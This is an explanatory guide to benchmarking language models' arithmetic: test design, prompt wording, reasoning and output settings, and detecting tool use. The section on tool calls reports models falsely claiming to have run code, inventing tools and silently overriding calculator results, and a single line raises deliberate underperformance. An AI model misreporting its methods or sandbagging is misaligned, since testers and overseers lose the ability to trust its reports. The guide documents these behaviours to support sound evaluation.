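The top three models made no errors on any product or on sums of up to 100 digits, the range in which the 2025 models struggled. A product of two 20-digit numbers has an arithmetic load of up to 1,600, more than four times the level at which Gemini 3.1 Pro began to fail earlier in the year. Some of the improvement may come from the set-up, since Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, while Mohsenvand gave the models a lot of room to write out their working.

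Mohsenvand called the models through their APIs but does not state that tools were off. The models probably did not use a code interpreter, because they made errors adding two 1,000-digit numbers, which an interpreter would add exactly. Gemini 4 Argon used up its token allowance on eight of those sums. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within theirs. Their wrong answers differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits but looked just like the right ones.

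The totals depend heavily on the lengths chosen. The ten-point gap between first and third place comes entirely from the twenty 1,000-digit sums, a length few users will ever need. Without them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon would both have 198 out of 200 and Claude Opus 5.5 would have 199.

Mohsenvand ran this comparison to test a different approach, which checks every possible step instead of a sample. In Sketchpad, a small model adds one column at a time and sees only three cells: a carry and two digits. The carry cell is blank or 1, and each digit cell is blank or holds one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. A model that handles all 242 correctly will add numbers of any length correctly, as long as the ordinary program that moves it from column to column works. Sketchpad has 2,446 views for all its operations, and the model handled every one correctly. Checking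 every step isn't possible when a model writes out its working in the ordinary way, because each step can depend on all the steps before it. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can then guarantee correct answers at every length.

### When every answer is "yes"

A test can use random numbers of a sensible length and still measure the wrong thing if every question has the same answer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including saying whether a number was prime. Accuracy on that task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

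All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". This change in the default answer looked like a collapse in ability because the original test contained only primes. The model's written working was no better as evidence of ability. In one transcript, the March version correctly listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and said that none of them divided it, without doing any division.

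Chen and colleagues later published figures for a set that included composites, on which GPT-4 fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers are composite, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the June result is consistent with guessing. The March result looks like real skill, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all the versions they tested were equally bad.

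The choice of composites could explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes, kept the results between 1,000 and 20,000, and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take shortcuts. Only about 5% of the composites in that range meet these conditions. Around two-thirds end in an even digit or a 5, so they are easy to rule out as primes. A program that answered "composite" for those numbers and "prime" for all others would also score about 84% on an even mix of primes and random composites.

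Guessing rarely helps with whole sums and products, but it can raise a model's score when a tester marks individual steps. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, a model had to write down the carry at every column of an addition and got 49.4% of them right, compared with the 49% it would have scored by writing 0 every time.

### Method or memory?

Fresh problems rule out memorized answers, but a model's accuracy may still depend on how familiar the type of problem is. Researchers test for this by changing a detail that doesn't affect how the problem is solved.

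*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared a common formula with a rare one. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears all over the internet. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 takes the same steps but has no well-known use. GPT-4 did much better on the common formula. Since the amount of calculation is about the same, the difference most likely comes from the training data. GPT-4 may still have had a method for calculating the answers, because training on more examples can also make a method more reliable.

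A more drastic change is to replace the digits with other symbols. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues gave models additions in which, for example, Y stood for 7. Models that got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary additions right got at most 7.5% right with symbols. Someone who knows how to add could translate the symbols into digits, add, and translate back, but a model that knows how to add might still fail at the translation. Asking the model only to translate would show how many of the errors come from that step.

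Changing the number base keeps the familiar digits and the procedure children learn at school, but changes the addition facts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses additions and multiplications in base 10 and base 7, with 50 problems for each combination of base, operation and length from 1 to 10 digits. In base 7 a column carries when it reaches 7, so 45 + 36 is 114. A model that has only memorized the base 10 facts will write 81.

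Balter and colleagues gave models the same 10,000 multiplication problems as typed text, as images and, for some models, as audio. They also compared numerals with number words. In separate checks, the models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. The table gives the arithmetic load at which each model's fitted accuracy falls to 50%, so a higher figure is better.

| Model | Numerals | Words | Image of numerals | Image of words | Audio |
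|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results barely change when it hears the numbers instead of reading them, which suggests that it handles the problem in much the same way once it has taken in the numbers. If it relied on having seen typed products such as "47 × 36 = 1692", we might expect it to do worse with speech. It could still be turning speech into numerals and then relying on memory, so this test is weaker evidence that it uses a method than a change of base would be. Grok 4.20 does much worse with images of words, though not because it has trouble reading them. A tester who wants to measure only arithmetic should therefore type the problems as numerals and test pictures and speech separately.

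## Instructions and room for written working

The tester has to decide what to put in the prompt besides the problem and how much the model may write before it answers. These choices can affect a score as much as the length of the numbers in the problems. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems, many involving a good deal of arithmetic, when it had to answer immediately. It solved 91% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens for written working.

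### Storing partial products

Multiplying long numbers means multiplying many pairs of digits and keeping the results until they are needed. The table shows the steps for 4,827 × 6,391, starting from the ones column. The running sum in each column is the total of that column's digit products plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry.

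| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Tens | 7×9 + 2×1 | 0 | 65 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 7×3 + 2×9 + 8×1 | 6 | 53 | 3 |
| Thousands | 7×6 + 2×3 + 8×9 + 4×1 | 5 | 129 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 2×6 + 8×3 + 4×9 | 12 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×6 + 4×3 | 8 | 68 | 8 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 6 | 30 | 0 |

The final carry, 3, is the first digit of 30,849,357. The thousands digit depends on four products in its own column and, through the carry, on six more. A model that writes out its working can record 129 as text and reread it at the next column. A model that answers immediately has to keep track of all this internally, and it has to begin with the 3, which can depend on all sixteen products.

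Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what happens inside the small models that the University of Chicago's article describes. They trained the models from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all digits reversed so that the models could start from the ones column. After ordinary training, a two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never mastered the middle ones.

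Two changes to the training solved the problem. In the first, Bai and colleagues began with training examples that included written steps, then removed a few more steps each round until only the problem and the answer remained. This model got every test problem right. In the second, they added a training signal that pushed the model to represent the running sum internally at each digit, which brought accuracy to 99%. Both models answered directly, without written steps. They stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed, so a model can learn to do internally the working it would otherwise write out.

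These tiny models had learned only multiplication, so their failure after ordinary training doesn't set a limit for current models. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also disputes the explanation, arguing that multiplication seems to need distant digits only because models receive the numbers as a single line. If the digits are arranged on a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only nearby digits, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. On this view, written working is only a partial remedy, because it gives the model more steps but keeps the digits in a single line.

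### With and without working

Yuntian Deng's 2024 comparison of GPT-4o and o1 is now out of date. He told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication and o1 only beyond nine digits. He argued that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones, and that o1's failure to do so showed how poorly language models generalise. In Mohsenvand's test of October 2026, the top three models made no errors on products of two 20-digit numbers.

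In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how written working affects a model's ability to add long lists of numbers. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. The model then received a list of these words and had to add up their numbers. The researchers searched for the longest list that the model could add correctly at least 80% of the time.

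DeepSeek-V3 could not handle a list of four words when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason before answering, handled more than 100. The extra training may explain part of that difference, but models without it also handled longer lists when the prompt asked for step-by-step working. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. If errors are independent, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

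More working does not always help. In Ni's tests, Gemini 3 did slightly worse on the shorter number tasks with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found a similar effect on tasks about letters and strings, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without reasoning and 81.9% with it. The suggested reason is that working makes the format of the answer more variable, which lowers the score more than the working raises it on tasks the model already does well. The same could happen with short sums, so testers should try more than one reasoning setting if they can.

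### "Write just the answer"

Some models write their working in the reply. Telling such a model to write only the answer stops the written working, because the model has nowhere else to put it. Reasoning models write their working before the reply, often where the user can't see it, so the same instruction shortens the reply but doesn't stop the working.

A tester can easily miss a model's written working. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's newest models produce working that the customer pays for, but the interface returns an empty field in its place by default. Developers can ask for a summary but never get the full text.

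The default also differs between models. Working is off by default on Claude Opus 4.8 and on by default on Claude Sonnet 5, and developers can change either setting. They can't turn it off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. So if a tester sends the same bare request to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 can reason before it replies, while Opus 4.8 has to answer at once or work in its visible reply.

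OpenAI also rejects requests to set reasoning effort to "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Asking for only the answer in the prompt does not turn reasoning off, so these models' scores don't measure how well they answer without reasoning first.

Even when a model has a setting to turn off hidden reasoning, the tester should check that it worked. OpenAI's interface shows how many hidden reasoning tokens each reply used, and a count of zero confirms no hidden working. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users describe a bug in one of the company's two main interfaces. When they set the reasoning effort to "none" and also capped the output length, the model used up the whole allowance on reasoning and returned an empty reply.

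A model can also write out its working in a tool call. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.5 has used a Python tool as scratch paper on hard mathematics problems, writing long comments in programs that did little except print something simple.

### Reasoning effort

OpenAI's effort levels run from "none" and "minimal" up to "max", but each model supports only some of them, and the default varies by model. Some models have a separate "pro" mode that does more work at any given level. A reader therefore cannot tell from a model's name alone how much working went into a score.

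The amount of working can also vary at a given effort level. As Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, Claude decides for each request whether to reason and how much. In an arithmetic test, a model might answer two-digit problems at once and write several pages for twenty-digit ones. Its accuracy could dip at lengths in between if it underestimates how much working they need. Testers can check for this by recording the number of reasoning tokens for each problem.

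### Output limits

Hidden working counts towards the limit on output length, so a reasoning model can run out of tokens before it writes any of its answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for working and reply together when starting out with its models. A reasoning model limited to 300 tokens could run out on every problem and score zero without making an arithmetic error, even though 300 tokens is more than enough to write out an eight-digit product.

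A tester should count cut-off replies separately from wrong answers. Of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 failures on Mohsenvand's 1,000-digit sums, eight were cut off and three were wrong. Running the eight again with a higher output limit would show whether the model could have solved them.

A dispute in 2025 concerned this distinction. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero on puzzles above a certain size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another in at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed output limits, and reported that several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves to list. But most models had failed before reaching nine disks, where the full list takes only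 about 5,000 tokens. In a corrected version, Lawsen acknowledged that this was well below the limits and argued that the models had chosen to stop early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with 30,000 tokens, found no cut-off replies and concluded that token limits were not the main cause. Sinha and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the models had the right procedure, since they followed it for many moves, but then made mistakes in carrying it out.

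### Other text in the prompt

**System instructions** are text that a developer places before the user's message. An instruction to keep replies short could lead a model that does its working in the visible reply to write out fewer steps. The simplest choice is to leave the system instructions empty or, if the test uses any, to publish them word for word.

**Solved examples** show the model the form the answer should take. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B's score without reasoning rose from 89.9% with one example to 95.2% with four. The examples should not come from the test problems, and their answers have to be right. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers earlier in a conversation, models without reasoning made more mistakes later, but Qwen3 models with reasoning did not. One error can therefore lead to more, which is another reason to start a new conversation for each problem.

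**Repeating the question** can also raise scores. A model processes each token using only the text before it, so when it reads the 4827 in "4827 × 6391", it has not yet seen the other number. If the prompt contains the question twice, the model has already seen both numbers when it reads the second copy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) compared single and repeated prompts on seven models from early 2025 or before, using benchmarks that included mathematics problems but no plain arithmetic. Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved scores in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly lowered them in none. When the prompt asked for step-by-step working, repetition improved scores in 5 comparisons, lowered them in 1 and made no clear difference in 22, perhaps because models often begin their working by restating the question.

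Leviathan and colleagues found that padding the prompt with full stops did not help, but newer models can apparently use such padding. Without written working, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% on the competition problems mentioned above. Repeating the question raised this to 51%, as did adding a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. The prompt's description of the purpose of the counting made little difference, which suggests that the extra tokens themselves gave the model more room to calculate. Different prompts can therefore give a model different amounts of room even when it writes only the answer.

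### Choosing the wording fairly

Small differences in wording and layout can decide a result. With Sandoval's decimals, one format gave only wrong answers and another gave only right ones. A tester who tries a single prompt may choose a bad one and underestimate the model. Trying many prompts on the test problems and reporting the best score overestimates it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% with each of ten prompts, and the tester tries each prompt on 100 problems. If chance affects the ten scores independently, the best will average about 86%. The extra six points come from luck and would disappear on new problems.

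The solution is to choose the prompt on separate practice problems, which the same program can generate from a different random seed. For multiplication, the candidates might be:

- "4827 × 6391 ="
- "What is 4827 × 6391? Write just the answer."
- "Calculate 4827 × 6391. Work step by step and give the result on the last line."

The tester runs every candidate prompt on the practice problems, then picks one to use on the test problems. The report should include each candidate's exact text and practice score, so that readers can see how much the wording mattered. When several models are compared, each should get the same candidates and the same number of practice problems. If the test is meant to measure answering at once, the third prompt is not a candidate, because it changes the condition as well as the wording.

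Reading some of the practice replies also helps, because an automatic marker would count a refusal as a wrong answer. Anthropic warns that several current Claude models may refuse a prompt that tries to get their internal reasoning into the reply, so a request to "show all your reasoning" could produce refusals.

Bie and colleagues, by contrast, hold that wording should make little difference to an intelligent system if the question is clear, and they report that none of the other prompts they tried gave significantly better accuracy. Their standard makes sense for a claim about everyday use, since ordinary users don't test their prompts on practice problems. A model that adds correctly only when the question is on one line is unreliable for these users, whatever its best score. For such a claim, the tester should therefore run several natural wordings on the test problems and report the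 whole range of scores. One prompt that reliably produces correct answers is enough, however, to support a claim about what a model is able to do.

A model may also score below its ability on purpose, so a low score does not prove that it cannot do arithmetic, even with a carefully chosen prompt.

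## Keeping calculators and code out of the result

A code interpreter can multiply two 50-digit numbers exactly, so a model that can call one may get a perfect score on a multiplication test without doing any multiplication itself. To measure what the model can calculate on its own, a tester has to prevent tool use or at least detect it. Detection is hard because a chat product may not show that it used a tool, and a model that has called a tool may still not use the result.

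### What happens in a tool call

A language model can only write text, so it relies on the software around it to run programs. With a calculator available, a question about 4,827 × 6,391 might go like this:

1. The software adds a list of tools to the text the model reads. Each entry gives the tool's name, what it does and what input it needs.
2. The model writes a call in a fixed format, with the name of the calculator and the expression `4827 * 6391`.
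3. The software recognises the format, pauses the model and passes the expression to the calculator.
4. The calculator returns 30849357, and the software adds this number to the text.
5. The model reads the number and copies it into its reply.

How much of this a tester can see depends on where the tool runs. If the tester supplies the calculator through a developer interface, the tester's program receives every call and sends back every result. If the company runs the tool on its own servers, the tester has to rely on its record of the call. A chat window might show the code behind a small label, or only the finished answer.

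Reasoning models can also call tools during their hidden working. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it announced that its reasoning models could now use every tool in ChatGPT, including Python (quoted in thezvi's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*). A user who asked o3 to multiply two numbers and saw only the reply could not tell whether the model had worked out the answer in text or run code. Companies also change which tools are on by default, so anyone testing a chat product should check its settings on the day of the test.

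Even a log of tool calls can be incomplete. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, examined thousands of logs from models using tools and found that the software serving a model sometimes returned its tool calls as plain text. A program that counts only properly formatted calls would miss those calls.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of multiplication problems right by itself and 99% with a calculator. If it uses the calculator on 90% of the problems, regardless of their difficulty, it scores 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 93%. Under the same conditions, a model that got every problem wrong by itself would score about 89%, and one that got every problem right would score about 99%, a difference of only ten points.

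If the model with 40% accuracy used the calculator on only 10% of the problems, it would score 46%. Someone who knew a calculator was available might conclude that the model can't use one properly, when it rarely used one at all.

Models differ widely in how often they use the tools they are given. In WebChoreArena, a test of tedious tasks on websites, GPT-5 almost never used the calculator it was offered. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests models on multi-step tasks in realistic products, found that Claude Opus 4.8 used code on 99% of tasks when it was available. The tasks and tools were different, so these results don't show that one model generally uses tools more than the other. They do show that it is hard to predict whether a model will use a tool just from knowing that the tool is available.

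A model that calls the right tool can still give a wrong answer. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it sometimes miscopied the sum that its script had computed. A model may also reject a correct result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases of models solving mathematics problems with tools. In 40% to 60% of the cases that ended in a wrong answer, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Some of those tool outputs may have been wrong, since a program written by a model can contain the model's mistakes.

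Smaller models have more trouble both calling tools and interpreting the results. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 made successful tool calls 94.2% of the time and interpreted the results correctly 88.7% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the figures were 41.2% and 32.1%. A small model's low score with a calculator may therefore come more from trouble using the calculator than from trouble with arithmetic.

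### The same problems with and without tools

Running the same problems with and without a tool is the most direct way to measure what the tool contributes. Srivastava and colleagues tested nine models under five conditions: no tools, a calculator, a Python interpreter, web search, and all three together. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on some of the easier tasks.

| Task | No tools | Calculator | Code | Web search |
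|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 91.2% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 91.4% |
| Subtraction | 89.8% | 98.6% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| Multiplication | 82.4% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| Division | 78.6% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 78.8% |
| Sorting | 87.2% | 87.4% | 96.4% | 87.4% |

The calculator added about 16 points on multiplication and 18 on division. It made almost no difference to sorting, which a calculator can't do but a short program can.

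Web search hardly helped on any of these tasks, because a program had generated the problems and their answers were not online. On AIME24, a set of published competition problems from 2024, web search raised GPT-5's score from 72.1% to 89.3%. A tester who uses published problems therefore has to block web search as well as calculators and code.

The figures in the table are probably less precise than they look. Web search raised GPT-5's score by exactly 0.2 points on all 28 of the easier tasks for which Srivastava and colleagues give separate results. They used 100 problems per task for commercial models, so one changed answer would move a run's score by a whole point. Separate runs should have varied more than this by chance. The large gain from a calculator on multiplication is plausible, but small differences between the columns mean little.

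Their results for GPT-5 nano show how easily the effect of another setting can be mistaken for the effect of tools. On the easier tasks, the model scored 58.3% without tools, 62.4% with a calculator, 58.6% with web search, 71.8% with code and 96.2% with all three tools. It is hard to see why adding a calculator and web search to code would add 24 points. In a separate analysis, Srivastava and colleagues report that increasing the model's reasoning effort from minimal to high raised its score on the easier tasks from 52% to 96%. The run with all tools may also have used more written working, in which case tools explain only part of the increase. A fair comparison needs the same reasoning effort and output limit in both runs.

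Tools can also change which model looks best. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 329 puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model had to give a valid solution or correctly report that none exists. Each model was tested both without tools and with Python, which it could run for up to eight rounds, using libraries designed to solve such puzzles. These puzzles are far from plain arithmetic, but the comparison is among the largest for models from 2026. The table shows six of the twelve models.

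| Model | Without tools | Rank | With Python | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 1 | 80.9% | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 2 | 66.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 3 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 5 | 77.5% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 6 (tied) | 36.5% | 10 (tied) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 11 | 70.5% | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 points and moved from eleventh place to fourth. Without tools, it judged correctly in 72% of the puzzles whether a solution existed, but it often failed to produce one that met all the conditions, and Python libraries are good at that kind of search.

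Some of Sonnet's gain with Python may come from writing out its reasoning rather than from the computation. Pati and colleagues ran the model without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for hidden written reasoning, and in the condition without tools they asked for only a final answer. With Python, the model could write out reasoning between calls, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that reasoning from the effect of the solver.

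The effect of tools also depends on how many calls the tester allows. Pati and colleagues estimated from their logs that allowing four rounds instead of eight would have lowered models' scores by up to 37 points. Like the limit on output length, the number of calls allowed belongs in the report of any test with tools.

Tools can even lower scores. On an easier set of the same kind of puzzles, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 82.7% without tools and 71.8% with them. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) also found that tools gave small gains or lowered scores on mathematical tasks. This may be because running code replaced some of the model's written reasoning without improving the answer.

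### Which answers needed the tool?

A model that calls a tool and answers correctly may not have depended on the tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. It wrote Python code that loaded and displayed the same photograph, so the call gave it no new information. A model without tools got the right answer on its first attempt.

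Guo and colleagues studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two systems that answer questions about images and can write and run code. They compared each with two alternatives that had no tools. One was the same system with a prompt that forbade code, and the other was a model trained on similar material without tool calls. At least one of these alternatives also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools.

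These percentages somewhat favor the alternatives, which had two chances to match each success. Comparing DeepEyesV2 with and without tools avoids this problem. On problems where it called a tool, it was right both with and without tools 52.3% of the time and wrong both ways 29.0% of the time. Tools turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.3% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.4%. These changes nearly cancel out, so the total score doesn't show that tools changed the outcome of nearly one problem in five.

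Guo and colleagues then edited the logs before the system gave its final answer, deleting either the code or its result. On reasoning tasks, DeepEyesV2 had the same outcome as in the original run, right or wrong, on 82.9% of problems when only the code remained and 77.7% when only the result remained. Writing the code may have helped the model organise its thinking even without the result. For Thyme, the two figures were close, with the result-only figure slightly higher.

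Long multiplication differs from these image questions because the model often can't find the product without a calculator. The same comparison would probably show that many more answers depended on the tool. But a current model nearly always gets small products right, so most tool calls for them would be unnecessary, and a log full of those calls would be no reason to doubt that the model can multiply.

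### Giving the model a faulty calculator

Another way to find out where an answer came from is to make the calculator return wrong numbers. If the answer contains the planted error, the model must have relied on the calculator. If the answer is right, the model either calculated the number itself or detected a problem and tried again.

Adeniji and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They told the models to use the calculator but didn't mention that it might fail. Each calculator call had a 15% chance of returning a wrong result. Wrong whole-number results were off by 1 or 2 or had two neighbouring digits swapped, and other wrong results were off by 5%.

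In one case, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the call or mentioning the discrepancy, and solved the problem. Anyone who checked only that the log contained the call and that the final answer was right would have credited the calculator. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. Among planted errors whose outcome they could determine, the share of silent overrides ranged from 10% to 85%.

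In a chemistry task, the same models had to look up properties of molecules and then calculate with them. Several had repeated suspicious calculations in the arithmetic task, but none did so here, where they could not work out the answer themselves. A model can catch a calculator's mistake in 2 × 3 because it knows the answer, but it may miss a mistake involving larger numbers or unfamiliar quantities.

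In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) measured how much planted errors lower accuracy on 31 mathematics problems, corrupting at most one tool result in each. Claude Haiku 4.5 got every graded answer right with working tools but 72.4% (21 of 29) with a corrupted result. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 100% to 81.5% (22 of 27). When the test program prompted the models to check their work before submitting a final answer, both returned to 100%.

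Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi note that the problems were easy enough to solve mentally. Repeating a corrupted call also returned the correct result, so a model could recover without recognising the error. Even so, both models sometimes accepted a wrong number on problems they could probably have solved without a calculator. *Tools Fail* (2024) found that earlier models also often copied a broken calculator's output instead of relying on their own answer.

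A tester can use this method on plain arithmetic, but the choice of error matters. If the calculator returns 30,849,358 for 4,827 × 6,391, the model can reject the answer just by multiplying the last digits, since 7 × 1 is 7, not 8. Swapping two middle digits, to give 30,894,357, preserves both the last digit and the sum of the digits, so the simplest checks would miss the error. A model that still answers 30,849,357 after a single calculator call has almost certainly done the multiplication itself.

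### Why asking the model doesn't help

Asking the model whether it used a calculator is not a reliable check, because the model generates its reply the same way it generated the answer, and the reply may not match what the software did. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running code. DeepSeek V3 likewise invented the "computational tool" it mentioned in Anand's multiplication test.

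False claims of tool use make a model's own arithmetic look like a program's. Silent changes can do the same. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced 5 with 6, its written working gave no sign that the 6 hadn't come from the calculator. A tool's result can also be mistaken for the model's own arithmetic. *Tools Fail* describes models that copied a wrong result and then made up a justification for it, so a plausible explanation of a number is no evidence that the model calculated it.

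Asking the model not to use tools is only slightly better, because an instruction such as "do this without a calculator" leaves the calculator available and the model may call it anyway. If the tester can't see the tool calls, the model's claim that it followed the instruction is no more reliable than its other claims about its method.

### Checks that work

The simplest safeguard is to test the model through a developer interface, using requests that declare no tools. With an open model, the tester can also run it on a computer where no other program reads its output. The model can still write something that looks like a tool call, but no program will run it.

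The tester should save each complete request and response, including the tool list, any tool calls and their results, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens used. An empty tool list in every request and no calls in any response are evidence that the model worked without tools. Before relying on the logs, it makes sense to switch a tool on and ask a question likely to trigger it. If the call doesn't appear in the log, the lack of calls in the other logs isn't evidence that the model worked without tools.

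Automatic summaries of logs need checking by hand. Adeniji and colleagues used a program that looked for repeated calls to decide whether a model had verified a result. It missed models that had checked in other ways and counted models that were stuck in a loop. Cohen's kappa between the program's labels and those of human reviewers was 0.29, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

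A company may use a tool without recording it in the logs, so a few extremely long problems are a useful further check. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the best commercial models may use tools or generate code internally, although they offer no direct evidence. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers on paper takes 10,000 single-digit products. If a model supposedly without tools gives the exact 200-digit answer after only a few hundred tokens, it can't have written out all that working, and the most likely explanation is a hidden program. Errors that become more common as the numbers get longer, as they did in Mohsenvand's 1,000-digit sums, suggest that the model is doing the arithmetic itself.

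Finally, the tester can run the same problems again with a tool available and report, for each problem, whether the model was right in both runs, in neither, only with the tool or only without it. The tester should also report the share of problems on which the model called the tool. Suppose a model scores 60% without tools and 62% with a calculator. If it never called the calculator, the difference is probably chance. If it called the calculator on every problem, either the calls were wrong or the model didn't use the results, and the tester can find out which from the logs.

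### A benchmark that doesn't report its tool settings

*The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations in subjects such as loans, health and physics. The reference answers came from the calculators of Omni Calculator, the company where most of the researchers work. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Rounding or precision problems accounted for 34.7% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33.4%.

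The researchers used each company's own interface to test the models under normal conditions. They tested Gemini in Google AI Studio, a site for developers, and the others in standard chat interfaces. They do not state whether code execution or web search was on, or whether any model used them. Because readers can't tell which models had tools, the scores can't be taken as a measure of what the models can calculate either with or without them.

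A lottery question required the number of ways to choose 6 balls from 76, which is 218,618,940, but ChatGPT-5 gave 2,265,690,666. One line of Python would have produced the right number, so the model probably didn't use code for this step. It may have had no interpreter, or it may have had one and not called it. Switching a tool on would fix only the first problem.

Herambourg and colleagues conclude that language models can plan a calculation but can't yet carry it out reliably, and they recommend handing the computation to a separate program. Some of the products they tested may already have been able to do that. The results are good evidence that users of these chatbots often got wrong numbers in October 2025. They are weaker evidence about the models' own arithmetic, because some answers may have come from a separate program and because many questions required the model to choose a formula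 or make an assumption before calculating.

### Should a test allow tools?

On one view, a test of a model's arithmetic has to exclude tools, because otherwise it measures the calculator. Bie and colleagues accept that tools could probably fix the errors they found in long additions. They study unaided addition anyway, because they consider it a convenient way to discover weaknesses that nobody predicted. They argue that fixing such weaknesses one at a time is not a workable way to make systems reliable in general. A calculator would hide the misaligned digits and missed carries in their results, and testers still wouldn't know whether the model makes similar mistakes in tasks for which no tool exists.

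Others argue that people should judge a model by what it can do with the tools it normally has. Srivastava and colleagues compare a model that calls a calculator to a person who does the same, and treat knowing when to compute as part of solving problems well. Pati and colleagues similarly think the ability to use a limited number of tool calls is worth measuring in its own right. Using a spreadsheet doesn't make an accountant worse at the job, and a customer who needs a correct invoice has no reason to care which part of the software did the addition.

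Taking tools away may also be unfair to a model trained to rely on them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their own comparison, where forbidding code put the two systems in a situation they hadn't been trained for. The systems' scores mostly stayed close to the originals, but a model trained to send every multiplication to an interpreter might do worse without one than its underlying ability would allow. Its score without tools would still accurately predict its performance in an application that has none.

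A model's unaided arithmetic matters even to people who always have tools switched on. A model writing a long financial summary may run code for the main calculation and then add two figures in the text without using a tool. To catch mistakes in those sums, a test of the product should use realistic tasks and let the model decide when to call a tool. A test that tells the model to use the calculator for every step would measure how well it follows that instruction, and its results could be much better than ordinary users get.

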